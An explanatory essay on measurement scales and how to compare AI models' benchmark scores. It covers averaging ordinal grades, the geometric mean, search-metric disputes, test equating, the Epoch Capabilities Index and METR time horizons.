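|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals | Quartz is harder than chalk |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding any number | Temperature in Celsius | The gap between Rome and Oslo is twice what it was last month |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | This rod is twice as long as that one |
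| Absolute | None | Number of children | This family has three children |

Each type also permits the statements allowed by the types above it in the table. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's reasoning with the example of length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which the researcher used.

A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permissible transformation changes whether it is true. A meaningful statement need not be true or sensible. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, give the example of a claim that a Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane, which is meaningful because it is false in both metres and feet. "It is twice as hot today as yesterday" is not meaningful for temperatures in Celsius,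 because 20 is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

Reviewers' grades are ordinal, which makes averaging them risky. Suppose three reviewers grade two more models, C and D. All three call C "good", while D gets one "fair", one "good" and one "excellent". If "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models average 3. If "excellent" counts as 5 instead, D is ahead, 3.33 to 3. If the four grades count as 0, 1, 3 and 4, C is ahead, 3 to 2.67. All three codings keep the grades in order, so the grades alone do not determine which model has the higher average. The median, or middle grade, is "good" for both models under any such coding.

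Two models' average ordinal grades can sometimes be compared safely. The check is to sort each model's grades from worst to best and compare them place by place. If one model is never behind and is ahead at least once, it has the higher average however the grades are coded. C and D fail this check because C's worst grade is higher than D's, but D's best grade is higher than C's.

### The scale of a score and the scale of a construct

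A score can provide much more information about test performance than about ability. Model A's 98% is the exact proportion of the coding problems it solved, so a report can state that A solved 4 percentage points more of them than B and failed a third as often. Neither comparison shows how far apart the models are in coding ability. The 4 points might reflect a large difference in ability if the last few problems were extremely hard, or a small one if they were routine.

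Stevens later listed raw test scores as ordinal in a 1959 table, which appears in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*. Researchers still disagree about whether a statistical model can produce more than an ordinal scale by inferring ability from the questions that each person or AI system gets right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes both positions. Some researchers think differences or ratios on such scales are meaningful, because it makes sense to say that one student's odds of answering correctly are twice another's. Others point out that the ability scale, unlike scales of size or time, can be stretched in any way that keeps the order, and the resulting model will fit the answers equally well.

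| Metric | Scale type of the score itself | What it usually shows about the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | Absolute, as a share of the tasks | The order of ability on similar tasks |
| Preference rating | Interval | The order of quality, as the judges see it |
| Time horizon | Ratio | The order of ability on similar tasks |
| Attack success rate | Absolute, as a share of attempts or requests | The order of resistance to that attack, if the testing conditions match |
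| Reviewer's grade | Ordinal | The order of quality, with many ties |
| Composite index | Depends on the formula | An order that depends on the chosen weights |

Even the order can be wrong if the test is poor. Suppose a safety test asks a model to identify harmful requests, and 95% of the requests are harmless. A model that calls every request harmless gets 95% correct but catches no harmful ones. A model that catches every harmful request can score lower if it raises enough false alarms. This is a well-known weakness of percentage correct, usually called accuracy. Accuracy was still the most common metric in AI research in 2020, when *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) found that 38% of 2,298 benchmark datasets used it. About 77% of the datasets had results for only one kind of metric.

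The distinction between score and construct also applies to time horizon. Human working time is measured on a ratio scale, so B's horizon is about 1.67 times A's in any unit of time. But B may not be 1.67 times as capable, since Fithian found that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty.

Preference ratings such as Elo are interval scales. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often judges will prefer one to the other, and adding 100 to every rating leaves all the gaps the same. Artificial Analysis converts ratings to percentages by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Subtracting 500 lowers every model's score equally, so it cannot change their order in an average. The divisor can change the order because it determines how many percentage points a rating gap becomes. A lead of 200 rating points becomes 10 percentage points when divided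 by 2,000, but would become 20 if divided by 1,000.

Researchers can sometimes test whether a new ability scale is a ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) has language models continue sequences, and measures each sequence's difficulty by the length of its description under a chosen reference model. If the resulting scale is a ratio scale, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same number, as converting kelvin to rankine does. If the change also adds a constant, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, the scale is at most an interval scale. The paper checked this by correlating the abilities of twelve models across three reference models, but correlation alone cannot show that a scale is a ratio scale, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings also correlate perfectly.

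### Multiplying scores instead of adding them

Multiplying, unlike adding, gives the two invented models the same ranking in every unit. In hours, A gets 98 × 3 = 294 and B gets 94 × 5 = 470. In minutes, they get 17,640 and 28,200. B's product is about 1.6 times A's in both cases, because converting hours to minutes multiplies both products by 60.

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so it ranks models in the same order as the product does. It suits ratio scales because changing either score's unit does not affect the ranking. It does not suit interval scales, on which a permissible transformation can also add a constant. Ferrante and colleagues show this with five temperatures each from Paris and Rome. Paris has the higher geometric mean in Celsius (5.40 to 5.27), but Rome has the higher one in Fahrenheit (48.17 to 46.74). Rome has the higher ordinary average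 on both scales.

Philip Fleming and John Wallace made the best-known case for the geometric mean in a 1986 article on summarising computer benchmarks. Testers often divided each computer's running time by that of a reference machine, then averaged the results. An example from the article, reprinted by Smith (1988) in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, shows how this can go wrong. Processors X, Y and Z took 20, 10 and 40 time units on one program, and 40, 80 and 20 on another. If the two programs count equally, the average relative times are as follows (lower is faster).

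| Reference machine | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Y | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Z | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.00 |

Each processor looks fastest when it is the reference machine. With the geometric mean, all three processors tie at 1.00 whichever machine is the reference. Changing the reference multiplies every processor's result on a given program by the same number, as changing from hours to minutes does.

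Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent, but "consistently wrong". In the original example, the first program had a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. With these weights, Y has the longest average time (38 units, against 28 for X and 32 for Z) but the best geometric mean (23.0, against 26.4 and 30.3). Fleming and Wallace had used the same example to argue for an ordinary average of raw times, but they recommended the geometric mean for relative times. Smith thought that testers should total the times before comparing machines.

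Smith's objection is convincing when the scores add up to something people care about. Seconds add up to the time a user spends waiting. A model's costs per task add up to a bill, so a firm with a known mix of tasks should use an ordinary average of costs. Accuracy and time horizon have no similar total, so Smith's reasoning doesn't provide a rule for combining A's and B's scores.

The geometric mean doesn't give a definitive ranking either, because the result depends on how each quantity is expressed. A fails on 2% of the coding problems and B on 6%. Dividing the time horizon in hours by the error rate in percent gives 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for A and 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 for B, which puts A ahead instead. With the horizon in minutes, the figures are 90 and 50, so A is still ahead. Changing units doesn't affect the ranking under either the product or the quotient, but the two methods rank the models in opposite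 orders.

The two comparisons disagree because accuracy and error rate contain the same information but give different ratios between the models. A's accuracy is only 1.04 times B's, which is too little to offset B's horizon being 1.67 times as long. B's error rate is three times A's, which more than offsets B's longer horizon. A firm that has to repair the damage from every failure might care more about the ratio of errors, while one that is paid for each success and loses little from a failure might care more about the ratio of successes.

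Smith found a similar problem with time and speed. One of his computers took 1 second on the first program and 1,000 on the second, while another took 20 seconds on each. Averaging their speeds makes the first computer look ten times as fast as the other, although it takes 25 times as long to finish both programs. Invariance rules out sums like the one in hours and minutes, but someone still has to decide which quantity matters. When the scores come from different types of scale, theorems also leave very few rules to choose from.

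### The dispute over averaging search metrics

Researchers who study information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have argued for years about which of their metrics they may average. The main example is reciprocal rank. A search scores 1 if its first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and 0 if there is no relevant result.

In *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, Fuhr (2017) told researchers not to average reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the first relevant result. If one search engine puts that result in places 1, 2 and 4 on three searches, and another puts it in second place every time, the first engine has the better average reciprocal rank (0.58 to 0.5) but the worse average position (2.33 to 2). Fuhr also noted that falling from first place to second lowers the score as much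 as falling from second place to no relevant result at all. He concluded that reciprocal rank is only ordinal, and recommended averaging the positions instead.

The reversal does not show which average is wrong, any more than a disagreement between average time and average speed does. Fuhr's point about the steps is more important, but it depends on what users want. Tetsuya Sakai asked why users could not regard the two steps as equal. Moffat develops this objection by imagining a company that learns from market research that users would pay 1 cent for a search with a relevant result in first place, half a cent for one in second place, and so on. The average reciprocal rank is then the average income per search, in cents.

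Ferrante and colleagues reply that an interval scale must have equally spaced values, however good the reason for choosing the numbers. They propose "intervalization", which ranks every possible page of results by the metric and uses each page's rank as its score. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) defines the interval between two rankings by the possible rankings that lie between them, and proves that, under this definition, a metric is an interval scale only if its values are equally spaced.

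The dispute also affected reviewing. In November 2022, the chairs of a European conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that said reciprocal rank was hard to interpret as an interval scale. Moffat (2023) responded in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* with a quiz about eight professors whose salaries average $812.50 a week. Their university pays only four salaries, $700, $750, $850 and $1,000, depending on rank. Nicola Ferro, one of Ferrante's co-authors, told Moffat that averaging these salaries was not appropriate because they do not come from an interval scale. Moffat replied that the average would presumably become acceptable if the university could also pay $800, $900 and $950, even if nobody earned those amounts.

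Moffat seems right about the salaries. They are measured in dollars, not by the four professorial ranks, and a dollar adds the same amount to the payroll whoever receives it. Converting the salaries to euros would not change which of two departments paid more on average. Equal spacing between ranks matters when researchers know only the order of the ranks and must infer the size of the gaps from it.

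Ferrante and colleagues are right that an average depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, so justifying the order of the scores is not enough to justify averaging them. A company may have good evidence that users prefer a relevant result in first place to one in second, but this does not show that first place is worth exactly twice as much. Sakai and a colleague showed people pairs of result pages and asked which was more relevant. Such comparisons test whether a metric gets the order right, but they provide less evidence about the gaps. Moffat agrees that differences in the score have to match differences in usefulness, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

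Intervalization does not show that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in usefulness. Applied to reciprocal rank, it in effect scores each search by the position of the first relevant result. Falling from 99th place to 100th then lowers the score as much as falling from first to second, and Moffat doubts that users consider the two drops equal. Ferrante and colleagues say they aim only to keep a metric's order while making averages meaningful, not to make it a better measure of usefulness.

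Both sides also discuss a story by the psychologist Frederic Lord, in which a statistician averages the numbers on football shirts and remarks that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". Ferrante and colleagues cite a later analysis that explains the average was useful for finding out whether someone had tampered with the machine that gave out the numbers, not for learning about the players. Averages of AI scores need to be interpreted with the same care. Scores on a 100-question test are equally spaced, so it makes sense to average the number of correct answers, but this doesn't show that going from 50 to 51 takes as much ability as going from 98 to 99.

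Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal data broke his own rules, but he thought that banning it would probably serve no good purpose, because it often led to useful results. He wrote that the error depends on how unequal the steps on the scale are. For a buyer whose work resembles the test, each solved task may be worth about the same, and the average is then a good guide to the model's value. Someone who cites the same average as evidence of general ability needs to show that the steps are roughly equal, or that the ranking would stay the same if they were not.

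## Placing models on one scale when they took different tests

In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. The month before, Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of that exam. Because the exams differ, the scores don't show that Fable leads by 6 points, though it may well be the stronger model. The same model would probably score higher on HLE-Diamond than on the original if its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, mostly removed questions with wrong answer keys, and lower if they mostly removed easy questions. Fable also had access to tools, and its score came from its own developer.

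Comparing the two models requires either testing both on the same questions or working out which score on the original exam corresponds to 68% on HLE-Diamond. The second approach is a form of linking, which is any statistical method for relating scores on one test to scores on another. Educational testers have used linking for about a century.

### Equating, calibration and concordance

The strictest kind of linking is equating, which testers use for different versions, or forms, of a single test. During the First World War, the US Army used several forms of its Army Alpha intelligence test to prevent cheating. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes how the Army's testers assigned questions to forms at random, kept the forms that proved about equally hard, and treated their scores as interchangeable. Testing companies now adjust the scores as well. They might give two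 forms to two large random groups and match the scores that the same share of each group falls below. If 70% of one group scores below 40 on the first form, and 70% of the other group scores below 43 on the second, then 40 on the first form counts as 43 on the second.

After a successful equating, it no longer matters which form a person took. Moses lists six requirements for this.

| Requirement | What it means | How a comparison of AI models could break it |
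|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both forms measure the same property | One exam rewards recall and the other rewards long calculations |
| Same conditions | Instructions, timing, aids and scoring match | Only one of the models has tools |
| Equal and high reliability | Both forms are precise, and equally so | One benchmark has 1,000 questions and the other has 50 |
| Equity | Nobody, at any level of ability, has a reason to prefer one form | A weak model gains from taking the noisier test |
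| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group it is based on | The conversion works for one developer's models but not for another's |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back gives the original score | The conversion is a prediction of one score from the other |

Real tests never meet all six requirements perfectly, and Moses treats them as goals. The reliability requirement matters even when two forms are equally hard on average. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) repeats some testers' lore that a student who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable form, because its larger margin of error gives a better chance of an undeservedly high score. A developer with a weak model could likewise benefit from a small, noisy benchmark, especially if they can run it several times and publish the best result.

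The symmetry requirement rules out ordinary prediction. Suppose two tests have the same average of 50, the same spread, and a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction for someone who scores 70 on the first test is 66 on the second. But the best prediction for someone who scores 66 on the second test is about 63 on the first, not 70, because predictions move towards the average in both directions.

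Calibration is a looser kind of linking, for tests that cover the same subject but differ in length, difficulty or precision. Testers use it to relate a short screening test to the full version, or a test for younger pupils to one for older pupils. They usually use item response theory to estimate how hard each question is and how able each person is, based on who answered which questions correctly. Once they have done this for a large bank of questions, they can compare people who answered different questions from the bank. Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond might be suitable for calibration. If the two versions share enough questions, comparing the models' scores on those questions, under the same conditions, would be simpler.

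Concordance links tests that measure similar things but follow different designs, such as the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admission tests. A concordance table matches scores that have the same rank among students who took both. This helps a college that receives both kinds of score, but it doesn't make the tests interchangeable. A student whose strengths suit the ACT will tend to do better on it than the table suggests. Moses also notes that a different group of students would have produced a somewhat different table.

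AI models rarely take tests in a way that would allow equating. Evaluators usually give new, hard benchmarks to new models and seldom run them on older models. Moses discusses a similar case, adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses harder questions for people who are doing well. People of different ability therefore take tests that differ in difficulty by design, and often in content. Moses concludes that this rules out equating, although weaker links may still be possible.

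### Why a common scale for American school tests failed

In 1997, President Clinton proposed national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested statistically linking existing tests to make their results comparable without a new test, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether this was feasible. The council's report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), concluded that putting all the state and commercial tests on a single scale was not feasible, and that linking a smaller set would be little easier unless the tests were very similar.

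The committee accepted that statisticians can calculate a link between almost any two tests. They could even link a reading test to a mathematics test, but a teacher could not judge how well a child reads from a mathematics score converted to the reading scale. The committee worried that people would draw false conclusions from linked scores. It found that a link's validity depends on the tests' content, format and margins of error, on how people use the results, and on what is at stake for those taking the tests.

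An earlier attempt, the Anchor Test Study of 1972 and 1973, supported this caution. Researchers linked eight reading tests, using 21 groups of about 5,000 students. The linked scores were reasonably accurate, but the study was out of date when it was published, mainly because the tests had changed. The relationships between the tests were similar for boys and girls but not for different racial groups.

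North Carolina linked its mathematics test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what US pupils know. The link predicted statewide results with modest error, but the researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, so it was not suitable for converting an individual child's score. A link between AI benchmarks could similarly be accurate on average but wrong for a particular developer's models.

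A link between two tests can also become less accurate over time when one test has higher stakes. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the state tests, which brought rewards or penalties, than on NAEP, which did not. The committee attributed this to teaching that had moved closer to the state tests, making them easier for each new group of pupils. An old link would then overstate how well later pupils would do on NAEP. Developers can cause the same problem by training models for a well-known benchmark.

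California considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked tests, with financial rewards for schools that did well. Many people feared that districts would pick the test closest to what they already taught, and the state eventually chose one test for all districts. AI developers can similarly choose which benchmark results to publish.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

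Despite these difficulties, Epoch AI publishes a common scale for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that every score roughly follows one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The formula comes from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

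Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI indicate the same capability. A given capability below the two benchmarks' shared difficulty corresponds to a lower score on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

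Researchers know only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them. This works because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. If the same models do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first is probably harder, and a given score on it indicates more capability. The data covered only about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because such models do little to link benchmarks.

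The scores alone cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit. α(C − D) stays the same if we add 10 to every capability C and difficulty D, or if we double them all and halve every slope α. An interval scale allows both changes, though whether equal gaps on the index represent equal gaps in capability is a separate question. The Celsius scale fixes its zero point and unit with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

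Epoch AI now estimates a range of plausible values for every model except the two whose values it has fixed. These ranges can be wide enough to make a ranking uncertain. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 an index value of 149.93, with a range from 146.57 to 152.57, which is too wide to tell whether the model was ahead of GPT-5.

Before fitting the formula, Epoch adjusts some of the percentages. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a score that a model could get by guessing counts as zero. Epoch also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% on its three easier tiers, so Epoch raises scores on those tiers to make the highest achievable score 100%.

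### Two models joined through a third

An invented example shows how the method compares models that have no test in common. Model E took only test 1, model F took only test 2, and model G took both.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 73% | Not tested |
| Model F | Not tested | 62% |
| Model G | 50% | 27% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of test 1 at 0. G scored 50% on test 1, so its capability is also 0. G's 27% on test 2 corresponds to −1 on the logistic curve, so the difficulty of test 2 is 1 unit above G's capability, at 1. E's 73% on test 1 corresponds to +1, so E's capability is 1. F's 62% on test 2 corresponds to +0.5, so F's capability is 1.5.

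F is therefore ahead of E, although its score is 11 percentage points lower. The formula also predicts that F would get about 82% on test 1 and E would get 50% on test 2. Giving F test 1 or E test 2 would be a good check on the link.

The comparison between E and F depends heavily on G. If G's developer had trained it on material similar to test 2, G might have scored 38% on that test instead of 27%. Test 2 would then seem easier, F's estimated capability would fall to 1, and F would tie with E. If G had scored 50%, E would be ahead.

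G's two scores also don't determine the slope of test 2, because slopes of 1 and 2 both fit the four scores perfectly. If the slope is 2 instead of 1, the difficulty of test 2 becomes 0.5 and F's capability becomes 0.75, which puts F behind E. Scores from a second model that took both tests could determine the slope. If it scored 73% on test 1, a score of 50% on test 2 would mean the slope is 1 and F is ahead, while a score of 73% would mean the slope is 2 and E is ahead.

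Links between benchmarks are weakest where few models have taken both, or where nearly all the scores are close to 0% or 100%. At the flat ends of the S-curve, even a large difference in capability barely changes the score. Few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%.

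By September 2026, the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam but not HLE-Diamond, so Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond could not count toward its index value. To add HLE-Diamond, Epoch would need results on it from many models that had also taken other benchmarks.

### How well the formula fits

Ho and colleagues used R² to measure how well the formula's predictions matched the actual scores. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average score. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers had used the same scores to estimate the capabilities and difficulties.

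Their comparison with METR's time horizons was a stricter test because the horizons were not in the data. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85. The same method gave a median R² of 0.62 when applied to each of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Epoch has since added time horizons to the index, so they are no longer an independent check.

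The results also changed little when the researchers used a different benchmark as the anchor. A straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, predicted held-back scores about as well as the S-curve did. In 100 trials, they removed some of the benchmarks at random and measured how fast the leading models improved. The estimate was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials, close to the original 0.55.

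These checks support using the index to follow broad trends over several years. They give less support to a close comparison between two current models, because the formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names this pattern after the Claude models, which at the time tended to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

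Such differences can distort a link. In the small example, suppose test 1 covers coding, test 2 covers images, and G is much better at coding than at images. Test 2 will then seem harder than it is for most models, and F will get too much credit for its score. Adding more models like G would make the estimate look more precise without removing the error.

The choice of benchmarks matters in the same way. An index with mostly coding benchmarks would favour Claude models, and one with many image benchmarks would favour Gemini models. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. Fitting the formula to individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks do not publish results for each question.

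Differences in testing conditions also weaken the comparison. Many of the scores come from outside sources, which often run different models with different supporting software. Epoch also takes each model's best result on a benchmark across effort settings. This is reasonable for estimating the most a model can do, but it favors models that evaluators have tried at more settings.

The index uses a form of calibration, but its benchmarks differ at least as much in content and conditions as the school tests that the National Research Council's committee refused to put on one scale. It seems safer to treat an index value like a concordance table, as a rough guide that depends on which models and benchmarks went into it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its field, and that a model's value can shift when Epoch adds data about other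 models. The *Overview* also points to separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which are probably more useful to someone who needs a model for only one of these.

### Is there one capability to measure?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capability, and say they used one because it was the simplest approach to try. The best evidence for using a single number is that different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same domain, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different domains.

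A correlation of 0.68 would be surprisingly high if skill at mathematics had nothing to do with skill at coding. But even tests with a correlation of 0.79 can differ in real ways. When Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, the old and new 8th-grade mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81, which the National Research Council described as high but still a sign of substantive differences between them.

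Epoch AI's figures also depend on which models are in the data. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. As Epoch notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark that covers a long period will tend to correlate with others like it. The time-horizon results, for example, ran from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, which would rank higher on almost any test.

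An invented example with six models, two from each of three years, shows how misleading this can be. In mathematics, the oldest pair scores 20% and 30%, the middle pair 50% and 60%, and the newest pair 80% and 90%. In coding, the two models in each pair swap scores. The rank correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.83, which is higher than Epoch's median within a single domain. Yet in every year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. An index that weights the two tests equally would show steady progress, but it would give the two newest models the same score, so it wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

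A correlation like this can arise because developers keep using more computing power and better data, which improve many skills together. It holds for the models built so far and could weaken if developers began training models for narrower purposes. Correlations can also arise without any single underlying ability. If two tests each draw equally on ten unrelated skills and share eight of them, their scores will have a correlation of about 0.8. A high correlation therefore makes one number a convenient summary for existing models, but it does not show that the number measures one real quantity.

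Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single scale of intelligence must be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort them into types or weight each type. An index could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but some other index, about equally plausible, would always give a very different result.

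This argument also applies to the Epoch index, even though nobody sets its weights by hand. The formula calculates from the scores how much each benchmark reveals about capability, but it can use only the benchmarks that someone decided to write and Epoch decided to include. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Those criteria are reasonable for an index that businesses and researchers will use, but they still reflect a choice about which goals count.

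Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using human tests to judge the general intelligence of AI. In people, skill at the puzzles in an IQ test may go along with broader abilities, but language models can score above the human average on such tests while failing at tasks that most people find easy. In educational testers' terms, the link between the puzzles and the broader abilities is not population invariant. The link could also differ between older AI models and a new kind of model trained differently. The National Research Council's *Coming to Terms* distinguishes a link's accuracy, which improves with more data, from its consistency across groups, which depends on the tests and on what the test-takers have learned. Scores from hundreds of similar models could make the Epoch index precise for those models but still leave it unreliable for a very different one.

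D'Ambrosio and Hedden's argument still allows many comparisons. GPT-5 would beat GPT-2 on almost any reasonable mix of tasks, so it is definitely more capable in their sense, even if no index is uniquely correct. The argument matters much more for two leading models whose ranks swap when Epoch adds a few benchmarks.

An alternative is to give each model a profile instead of a single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with a method called ADeLe, which has 18 scales for the demands a question makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model rates each question on every scale using written rubrics. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

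ADeLe rates questions by their content, so two models can have comparable profiles even if they never answered the same questions and no third model took both tests. The method depends on the rubrics and on the language model that applies them. If the ratings are too low for one test's questions and accurate for another's, the profiles will be misleading. Each test also needs enough questions at different levels of demand to show where a model starts to fail.

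A buyer with a particular job in mind may need only a profile, because the buyer can rate the job's tasks on the same scales and see which abilities those tasks require.

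## Claims about how much more capable a model is

Buyers and regulators often want to know not only which model is ahead, but also by how much, or whether progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at that company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A ranking of models is not enough to give a claim like this a definite meaning.

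| Claim | What capability must have for the claim to be definite |
|---|---|
| C is more capable than B | An order |
| The step from B to C was a bigger advance than the step from A to B | An order, and differences that people can rank by size |
| Capability is improving twice as fast as before | An interval scale |
| C is twice as capable as B | A ratio scale, with a true zero |

The requirement applies to capability as well as the score, so solving twice as many problems on a test doesn't make a model twice as capable.

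The Epoch Capabilities Index cannot show that one model is "twice as capable" as another, because its zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, a ratio of 1.15. If Epoch had fixed those two scores at 30 and 10 instead, the ratio would be 3, but the gaps between all models would be unchanged.

### The same progress as a line and as an exponential curve

On a chart of METR's time horizons, AI progress curves steeply upwards. On a chart of the Epoch index, it looks much closer to a straight line. Yet both charts show nearly the same thing, because METR uses a formula very similar to Epoch's:

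chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, t is the human working time for the task, β is a slope, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's formula. Replacing log h with capability and log t with difficulty gives Epoch's formula, so the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours have base-2 logarithms of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each doubling adds 1 to the logarithm even though it adds more hours than the previous doubling.

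Fithian estimated the abilities of AI systems from the tasks they solved, using a model that didn't assume a fixed relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is. After a change of unit and zero point, these estimates closely matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996).

METR reports that an exponential curve fits the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is good evidence that the horizons grew exponentially, but it can't show that capability did, because anyone who measures capability by how many times the horizon has doubled will see steady growth in the same data.

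### If minutes measured capability

METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if capability were proportional to minutes, this one version step would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI.

Using GPT-4 as the zero point doesn't settle which advance was bigger. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, so the advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, less than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. In doublings, the first advance was about 6.2 and the second about 1.3. Which was bigger therefore depends on whether minutes or doublings better reflect capability.

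The estimates are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central figure literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the time humans need for many of them is a guess. If Opus 4.5's estimate is correct, Opus 4.6's gain over it could be anywhere from 25 minutes to about 61 hours.

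People rarely judge human ability by directly comparing how long tasks take, which is a reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 was as big an advance as the odd result suggests. If an accountant completes a tax form in ten minutes and a beginner needs ten hours, the accountant is 60 times as fast, but few people would say 60 times as capable. Psychologists who model how long people take on test questions often assume that equal steps in difficulty multiply the time by equal factors. On that assumption, doublings measure capability better than minutes do.

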